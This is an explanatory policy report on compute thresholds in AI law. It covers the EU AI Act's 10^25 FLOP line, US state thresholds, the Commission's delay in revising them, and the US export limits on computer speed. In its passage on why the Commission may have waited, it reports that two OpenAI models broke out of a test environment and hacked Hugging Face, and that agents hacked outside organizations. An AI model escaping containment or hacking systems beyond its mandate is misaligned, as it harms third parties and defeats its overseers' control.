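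Outsiders also have to estimate many of the compute figures. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI may infer the figure from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model with a known figure of 7.9 × 10^24, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. The Commission can demand the real figures from a developer, so this is a bigger problem for researchers than for enforcement.

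Kumar and Manning also tried an indexed threshold, set at one tenth of the largest training run to date. It catches a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with almost no upward trend. This stability comes partly from their assumption that developers will keep dividing compute among training runs of different sizes much as they did before.

A line at one tenth of Grok-3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25, would drop 19 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator who wants to watch the leading models would probably be glad to drop GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But GPT-4 can do everything in 2026 that it could do then, so a regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability would need to know whether GPT-4 has that ability before dropping it.

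### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In 2024 developers improved models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more data. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from an index compiled by Epoch AI, on which the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year. If so, o3 was about 16 months of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4o, with little or no improvement in pretraining.

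The same pattern held at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the company's data, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 at the pretraining stage. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement.

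Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with later training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this happening. OpenAI's figures look like such a sign, but they show only that pretraining did not change, not that the later training used little compute. The AI Act and the New York law both count reinforcement learning towards the total, so a model that needs a great deal of it will still exceed their thresholds.

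DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, is the clearest case where the later training used fairly little compute. It builds on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts V3's training at 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that the later training was roughly 20 percent of R1's total, which makes the total about 4 × 10^24. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, with less than half the compute needed to cross the European threshold. No DeepSeek model is among Epoch AI's 33.

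How a developer counts reinforcement learning can greatly change the compute total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move of a practice game took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the practice games would therefore have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include them, because the games depended on what the program had already learned and would have been of little use for training another program. The same issue arises when a language model practises on mathematics problems, because it has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them.

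*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) tries to measure how much progress happens outside pretraining. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year at the open frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

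If it does, about half of recent progress would continue even if base models stopped improving. This supports part of Hooker's argument, since a measure of pretraining would miss that half. The other half would still depend on better base models, and compute is one of the main ways to get them. Heim still supports compute thresholds in the Joint Research Centre study he co-wrote, but for a narrower purpose. The study recommends using them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advises against using them to track a fixed level of capability.

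### Compute after training ends

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. The computation it uses for this is called run-time compute. No compute threshold in force counts it, because it happens after training.

In December 2024 the ARC Prize organisation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent at one setting and 87.5 percent at another that used about 172 times as much run-time compute. Its training compute was the same both times. The gain was expensive, but run-time compute gets cheaper, and a wealthy user can buy a lot of it. A regulator who tests a model on a small budget may therefore underestimate what such a user could do with it.

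Run-time compute also makes it harder to check what a developer declares. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to infer the training compute of reasoning models, because a high score may reflect long reasoning rather than a large training run. It judges that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25.

A weak model doesn't become a strong one just by running for longer. Erben and colleagues think a model needs a certain amount of pretraining before reasoning techniques work well across many kinds of problem. One recent estimate of the minimum is about 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training compute therefore helps show which models can benefit from running longer, but the minimum seems to be far below any legal threshold.

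### Distilled and modified models

Distillation lets a small model benefit from the training of a larger one. DeepSeek used R1 to generate several hundred thousand worked examples, then fine-tuned smaller models made by other companies on them. By DeepSeek's own measurements, one of these models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The 7-billion-parameter model's training took far fewer than 10^25.

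The comparison favors the small model because DeepSeek trained it for this kind of problem, while GPT-4o had far broader knowledge. But a regulator concerned about one dangerous skill also has to consider narrow models.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47 percent on the same competition after reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent after distillation from R1. The compute used to train the small model is therefore a poor guide to what it can do, because R1's training contributed so much.

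It isn't obvious how to count this compute. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the large model performs while it guides the small one directly, but not the operations used to train the large model. If the large model instead writes a set of examples that anyone could reuse, as R1 did, they would count none of the large model's operations. They admit that this fits awkwardly with the AI Act, whose introductory text lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

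Modified models raise a similar difficulty. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B model on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One of the last steps, training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised its average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training.

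Gains can be larger on a single skill. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Both of these changes fall far below that threshold.

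Combining models can instead make the total overstate capability. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. Their compute adds up to 10^26, but the combined model may be only slightly better than the best of the ten. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part. They recognise that a company could then hide compute by joining a large model to several slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that anyone does this.

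The unit of measurement isn't entirely stable either. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler additions. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate from energy use that the 6 in the standard formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model. A developer using this technique could then report nearly 40 times less compute for a model with the same parameter count and training data. No leading developer is known to train this way.

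### Which error matters for which aim

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the frontier, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the 10^25 threshold is meant to indicate which models have them. The threshold now errs mainly by including too many models. By the middle of 2025 it already caught at least 33, many of them well behind the frontier, while Erben and colleagues think a regulator should concentrate on 10 to 20. The number will keep growing unless the threshold is raised. The threshold also missed DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out, but such omissions seem to be far fewer. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the strictest class.

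New York's law targets something closer to an absolute level of risk, because it defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage rather than by comparison with other models. For that purpose, the threshold's main error is missing models that pose that risk. New York's threshold is about 24 times R1's compute.

There is less evidence for under-inclusion, though. Researchers can count the models above a threshold, but nobody has counted the dangerous ones below it. The measured cases mostly involve mathematics and puzzles, and a model that is good at competition problems may be no help in developing a pathogen. These cases show that models trained with less compute are gaining strong abilities, but not that any model now below 10^26 could cause a catastrophe. Still, one model that could would matter more than dozens of harmless models whose developers had to file a report.

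Lowering the threshold enough to track a fixed level of capability would give the Commission many more models to examine. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and the lowered threshold in the three-year example is only about four times that. Raising the European threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would leave the Commission fewer models to examine, but it would also exclude more of the models that are catching up with last year's leaders.

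## Who can revise an AI threshold, and why has it been slow?

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and the formal steps normally take about three months. In July 2025 it was preparing to tell EU governments how it planned to update the threshold. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have changed the threshold from the 10^25 FLOP that negotiators agreed on in December 2023. In the American states that have set thresholds, legislators seem to be the ones who decide whether to change them.

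### How the Commission can move the line

The Commission can change the threshold for all models under Article 51(3). It can also put a single model in the strictest class under Article 51(1)(b), even if the model's training used far less than 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission has a duty as well as a power to change the threshold. According to the official text in its *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". But the article sets no deadline, and the Commission judges what is necessary, so it would be hard to show that it had breached this duty by waiting.

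The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change, but the two support changes in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings 10^25 within reach of more developers. The phrase "state of the art" fits better with a threshold that rises with the leading models. The European Commission likewise describes the threshold, on a question-and-answer page, as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from "a handful of companies".

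To change the figure, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states and then adopt a delegated act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, extendable to six, as with a change to the high-risk list. A threshold adopted in early January 2027 would normally apply from early April, or from early July with an extension. According to *Chapter XI* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, the delegated act can enter into force sooner if Parliament and the Council both say they will not object. The Act sets no minimum time for the drafting and consultation that come first.

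Designating a single model takes fewer steps. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Parliament and the Council have no vote, and the Act sets no waiting period. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

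- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an estimate of its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

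According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore in principle designate a small model that runs capable agents, or one that a very large number of businesses depend on. This power could reach a model like DeepSeek-R1, which used less than half the threshold compute. But when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, the rules on general-purpose models were still months from applying.

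A developer has to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, but the Commission has to identify a model below it and justify applying the stricter rules to it.

### How a company can rebut the presumption

A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. The Commission's *Article 52* lets the company argue, when it notifies, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. A company will often know the compute total before the main training run begins, so the notice may be due long before anyone can test the finished model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines on these rules, confirms that companies may have to notify before training ends.

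The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains that the company can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof. According to Orrick, the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its actual or expected capabilities. A developer just over the threshold therefore presumably has a better chance of succeeding than one at ten times the threshold.

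If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the legal condition, so the company can't postpone its duties by starting a long argument.

A company whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

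Rebuttal could correct some of the over-inclusion that an old threshold causes, but only slowly, because someone at the Commission has to read the evidence for each model. A higher threshold would release all the models below it at once.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | What happened to the threshold |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree the AI Act, including the 10^25 line |
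| August 1, 2024 | The Commission's power to change the line begins |
| July 30, 2025 | MLex reports that the Commission will brief governments on an update in September |
| August 2, 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus without a higher threshold |
| February 2026 | News emerges of an internal note that lists a threshold review among the year's priorities |
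| April 9, 2026 | MLex reports that the Commission still hasn't committed to an update |
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, and the line stays at 10^25 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties |

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, written for MLex, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Act already allowed rebuttal, so they probably wanted a clearer or easier procedure. The Commission planned to present its ideas on September 18, 2025, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act.

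The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law because the Commission could change the figure on its own. When the Digital Omnibus came out that November, the technology lobby group CCIA criticised it as a missed chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold", Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple and Google.

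That choice probably made the companies wait longer for a new threshold. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, because legislators had to postpone the high-risk duties before August 2026. If the Commission had put a new threshold in the same package and legislators had accepted it, it would have been law by July 27. The delegated act was supposed to be quicker, but the Commission had no deadline for using it.

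The Commission kept the question on its agenda. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, though a review can end without a change. The headline also includes the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had given lower priority, but it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026.

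By April, MLex described the threshold as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and governments had asked for an update, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

Since then, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act or designated any model below the threshold. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Without that list, outsiders can't easily tell how many models are in the strictest class or whether any company has successfully argued that its model doesn't belong there.

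The Commission has moved another compute threshold much faster. In a 2025 working paper, it proposed 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It raised that figure tenfold, to 10^23, in the final guidelines that July, according to Orrick. The Commission could do this by publishing a new figure because the number was in guidance and companies weren't yet following it.

### Who gains from a higher line

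A company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, and test it against deliberate attacks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Since August 2026, breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

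If the threshold rose to 10^26, companies whose largest models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would no longer have any of these duties. These companies would gain the most, and France and Germany hope that some of them will be European. The leading American companies would gain less because their newest models would still be above the threshold, but they could stop applying the duties to many older models.

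A lower threshold would put new duties on developers of smaller models, who know what those duties would cost. The people it might protect, such as victims of a serious future cyberattack aided by a model below the current threshold, can't organize in advance because they don't yet know who they are. A leading company could gain from a lower threshold, since its smaller rivals would then have duties it already has. But leading companies are on record asking for the opposite, perhaps because they also develop small models.

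The Commission has its own reason to avoid a lower threshold, since it would then have to supervise more models. It can also answer concerns about small models by pointing to its power to designate them individually, though there is no public sign so far that it has used that power.

Some people object to using compute at all. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that capability tests are the best measure and that a compute threshold could include too many models. It accepts that compute might offer legal certainty in the near term.

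Flood map appeals have a similar imbalance, but owners who push for smaller zones usually do so against the independent evidence. In the European dispute, many independent experts also want an update, and Erben and colleagues recommend a higher threshold. A company that asks for a higher threshold may be acting out of self-interest and still be right, at least if the aim is to single out the leading models. Key West also kept its old map while FEMA considered an appeal, whereas an AI company that contests its classification and loses has owed the duties all along.

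### Why the Commission may have waited

The public record doesn't show why the Commission has waited. One possible reason is legal predictability, which Bertuzzi presents as in tension with keeping the rules up to date. Predictability is a better argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. If the threshold rises, a company may lose some money it spent preparing for duties it no longer has, but it won't suddenly be breaking the law.

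The Commission also had other work to finish before August 2026. Its top internal priority was a measure setting out the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines. Doing this first made sense because the level of the threshold would have mattered much less without enforcement.

The Commission would also have to decide whether the threshold should cover the leading models or all models above a fixed level of capability. Any new figure would draw objections and might be out of date within a year, so keeping the old one may have seemed safer. This explanation fits the facts, but there is no direct evidence that officials reasoned this way.

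Raising the threshold became harder to defend in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how governments could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). By mid-October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). After these events, releasing dozens of models from safety duties would look odd, even if none was near the frontier. But the events can't explain why nothing changed in the year before them.

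A different threshold wouldn't have settled the OpenAI case either. One of the two models was the company's flagship, which would almost certainly exceed any threshold anyone has seriously proposed. The legal difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes in a summary of New York Times reporting. The Commission can't remove that exemption by changing the compute threshold.

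### How many models the regulator can examine

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Uuk summarizes New York Times reporting that put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September.

The table divides published counts and forecasts of models by a staff of 36.

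| Which models the line catches | Number of models | Models per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 to 20 most advanced, as Erben and colleagues suggest | 10–20 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Known models above 10^25 in mid-2025 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Forecast above 10^25 at the end of 2028 | 103–306 | 2.9–8.5 |
| Known models probably above 10^23 in May 2025 | 324 | 9 |

These ratios are only a rough guide. Developers do most of the testing themselves, so the regulator mainly checks their work, and it can often check several models from one company together. But some of the 36 people must spend time on other tasks, such as investigating incidents.

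The regulator can also get outside help. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance, including safety and security tests of agents. But its own staff must still decide which results to believe and what to require of a company.

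If the line were near 10^23, the Commission's present staff probably couldn't look closely at most of the models above it. Such a line could still do some good if it carried only duties that need little supervision, such as reporting serious incidents. The staff shortage is partly a political choice. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has criticized the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI and considers enforcement of the Act "not on the level" it should be, Uuk reports. A larger team would make a lower line more practical, but not necessarily a good idea.

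### Who can move the American lines

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them, and it is free to ignore the recommendations. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its own threshold but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

New York and Illinois both put the 10^26 figure in statute. An agency can't change a number in a statute unless the statute allows it, so any revision most likely has to come from the legislature in both states. New York's legislature made the state's one revision so far, the switch to a revenue test for large developers.

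The switch came only about three months after the governor signed the original act, but New York was copying a test California already had. The three states now have nearly the same thresholds, so a legislature that changes its own will give developers a different rule to follow in that state. That may make each legislature reluctant to go first. The revenue threshold will also need review, because inflation and growth will push more companies past a fixed $500 million.

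South Korea's government has more freedom to revise its threshold because the 10^26 figure is in a presidential decree, which the government can change without the legislature amending the act. The July 2026 revision reportedly left the figure unchanged, so an easy procedure doesn't guarantee that the threshold will be updated.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three congressional proposals from late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its reach would depend heavily on who defines "advanced". The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's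 FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

A regulator that can block a model based on test results has less need to change a compute threshold, although it still has to decide which models to test. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states would still have to update their own thresholds.

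## What happened when export law set a limit on computer power?

The closest precedent for a compute threshold in AI law is the limit on computing power that the US applied to exports of high-performance computers. Presidents raised that limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, while the EU's compute threshold has stayed at the same figure for about three years. However, the US government kept the same unit of measurement for about 15 years, including several years after its own experts had stopped trusting that unit.

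### What the limit measured

From 1991 to 2006, the US Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating came from a formula based on a computer's design and indicated raw speed, though two computers with the same rating could perform quite differently on a real problem. The government worried mainly that fast computers would help other countries design weapons, especially nuclear ones.

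GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes how the government sorted countries into four groups in January 1996, with different export rules for each. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were almost impossible. The limit mattered most for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell these countries any computer above 7,000 MTOPS, or above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or had links to weapons of mass destruction.

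The exporter therefore had to work out what kind of buyer it had, which was particularly hard in China. It also had to keep records of its sales above 2,000 MTOPS. A licence often came with conditions on where the computer could be and how the buyer could use it.

### Seven increases in ten years

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from 1992. The table shows the level above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia.

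| Year of change | Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Starting point |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold, but unevenly. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then the government raised it five times in two and a half years. The government had based the 7,000 figure partly on a Stanford University study, which predicted that computers of that speed would be widely available by 1997, but the figure was still in force two years later.

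Ordinary computers were also getting faster.

| Date | Ordinary product | Its rating in MTOPS | Limit divided by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II | 408 | 17 |
| August 2000 | Fastest mass-market chip | 3,000–4,000 | 7–9 |
| Early 2002 | Intel's Itanium chip | 6,500 | 29 |
| 2004 | Most new desktop computers | 6,000–12,000 | 16–32 |

Between 1998 and 2004, the limit grew about 27-fold and desktop ratings grew roughly 15- to 29-fold, so the limit more or less kept up with ordinary computers. The products in the table aren't strictly comparable, since some are chips and others are whole computers, but the gap between the limit and desktop ratings clearly narrowed before the limit's increases in 2001 and 2002 widened it again.

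The increases in the limit made exporting easier. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while recorded exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330. GAO cautions that the change in the rules may not explain all of this. Most of the computers exported after the change had ratings between 2,000 and 5,000, a range that was becoming common.

### The waiting period set by Congress

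At first the president could raise the limit without waiting for Congress. After the 1996 increase, 17 American computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the group of countries that included China and Russia. If an agency such as the Defense Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

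The president could raise this notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, all the military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

In August 2000, President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the waiting period kept the notification level at 12,500 until February 26, 2001. During those six months, a company selling a 26,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China still had to notify Commerce, and one objection could force it to apply for a licence.

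Industry's supporters wanted a shorter wait, and a House bill introduced in February 2000, *HR 3680*, would have cut it to 30 days. Congress settled on 60 days that October. McLoughlin and Fergusson in one place give the earlier wait as 120 days, but that was the wait for moving a country into a less restricted group.

| Report or announcement | New notification level | When it took effect | Approximate wait |
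|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Around February 1, 2000 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 14, 2000 | 6 months |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 | February 26, 2001 | 6 months |
| January 2, 2002 | 190,000 | March 5, 2002 | 2 months |

### A business server just below the limit

Because of the long wait, officials had to base the limit on computers that weren't yet on sale. Before the August 2000 increase, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the industry expected to release a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn. A computer with four of these chips would be rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, above the existing limit of 20,000. The administration also expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. It therefore raised the limit to 28,000.

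These were commercial machines that manufacturers planned to sell in large numbers, and they came within 2,000 MTOPS of a limit meant for supercomputers. Less than five months later, Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. He also recommended ending the controls on high-performance computers because there was no meaningful standard for them.

### What industry and the auditors disagreed about

Computer companies argued that the limit couldn't keep up with ordinary products and that they would lose sales to foreign rivals. Computerworld quoted one critic who called controls on mass-produced desktop systems "unnecessary and burdensome". The companies also argued that export sales paid for the research that kept American technology ahead, including the technology the military bought.

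GAO repeatedly found that the government had raised the limit without properly assessing the risk. The law required the August 2000 report to Congress to cover all 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, but the report discussed only 22. The administration took its information from a 1998 study, which stated that it couldn't determine which countries could use the computers for which military purposes.

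Industry's forecasts weren't always right either. The January 2002 increase was based on a prediction that servers with 32 Itanium chips, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten companies the president's report had named as makers of such servers, and that only one was producing them in May 2002. Commerce hadn't done its own study of foreign suppliers, because industry had already made its case informally.

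The lost sales were probably small at that point. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. This weakens the case for raising the limit quickly, although the controls could still have hurt business, since some customers may have avoided American suppliers altogether.

GAO and the State Department also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. GAO saw this as a reason to study the security risk before letting other countries buy these computers freely. The State Department agreed that the president's report had gaps, but thought GAO had missed the implication that weapons designers could already do most of their work on uncontrolled computers, only a little more slowly.

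Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on the market and the government's ability to enforce it, rather than on the computers' military uses. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit was soon 19 times that. A computer that could help design a warhead in 1999 could still do so in 2002, even though it had become too common to need a licence.

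Raising the limit frequently kept ordinary trade moving, but it didn't establish how much computing power was dangerous. The same problem arises when regulators raise an AI threshold to keep up with the largest training runs.

### How clusters got around the limit

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around it by linking many smaller machines into a cluster, which divides a large calculation into parts and works on them at the same time. Each machine could be legal to export without a licence. By May 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set the following year.

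Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. But the computers lose time exchanging results, so adding up their performance ratings overstates what the cluster can do. Some calculations are also hard to divide among machines, and the buyer may need skilled staff to keep the system running.

The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. But an October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters didn't match the performance of supercomputers from American companies, and it advised against using them as a reason to lift controls on every high-performance computer. If that study was right, the limit still delayed some buyers, though it couldn't stop determined ones. Raising the limit to 190,000 then saved those buyers the trouble of building a cluster.

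MTOPS had technical faults too. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and did not measure how quickly the chip could retrieve data from memory. It also counted simple operations that had become common in cheap chips for handling sound and video. This could make a computer look up to twice as good at scientific work as it was.

GAO recorded several ideas for replacing the limit with one that moved automatically. One would have tied it to the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Another would have let a company export a computer more freely once it had sold enough of them in the United States. Either would have meant fewer arguments over each new figure. But a government official objected that a limit based on sales would have nothing to do with national security.

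### A new measure in 2006

By 2000, government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated. The Commerce Department maintained that the 1998 law required its use, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. The United States and Japan eventually proposed a new formula, and in December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to adopt it.

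Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, reported the change to Congress on February 3, 2006, and it took effect on April 24. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the official rule, replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops:

adjusted peak performance = peak speed × weight

Peak speed is the number of high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can do each second, in trillions. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialized chips in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75, which a computer with vector processors reached at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and one with other processors reached at 2.5 trillion.

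The new formula no longer added up the machines in most clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives two examples that use processors of the same speed. In one, a company links ordinary four-processor servers through a standard office network, and the cluster is rated 0.00624, the same as a single server, however many servers it contains. In the other, a Cray supercomputer joins 1,024 processors through its own specialized network and is rated about 1.6. A cluster of 256 of the four-processor servers would have as many processors as the Cray, but its rating would be less than 1 percent of the limit.

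This made the rule easier to enforce, because the government could still hope to control specialized supercomputers but had largely given up on ordinary clusters. The rule cited Chinese clusters among the world's fastest computers as a reason for the new limit. A cluster's computing power could keep growing without affecting its legal rating.

Changing the limit took two to six months under the 1998 law, but replacing the measure of computer power took much longer. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls in 1995, more than ten years before the government replaced it. An AI regulator that can change a threshold quickly could still be slow to replace training compute if it becomes a poor measure.

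### Computers sold and computation performed

The export limit applied to the speed of the computer being sold, whereas an AI compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer at the 2002 limit could do about 190 billion operations a second and would take roughly 1.7 million years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

An AI threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, so a developer can't get around it by dividing the run among a thousand small, linked computers. Other methods, such as distillation, do get around it.

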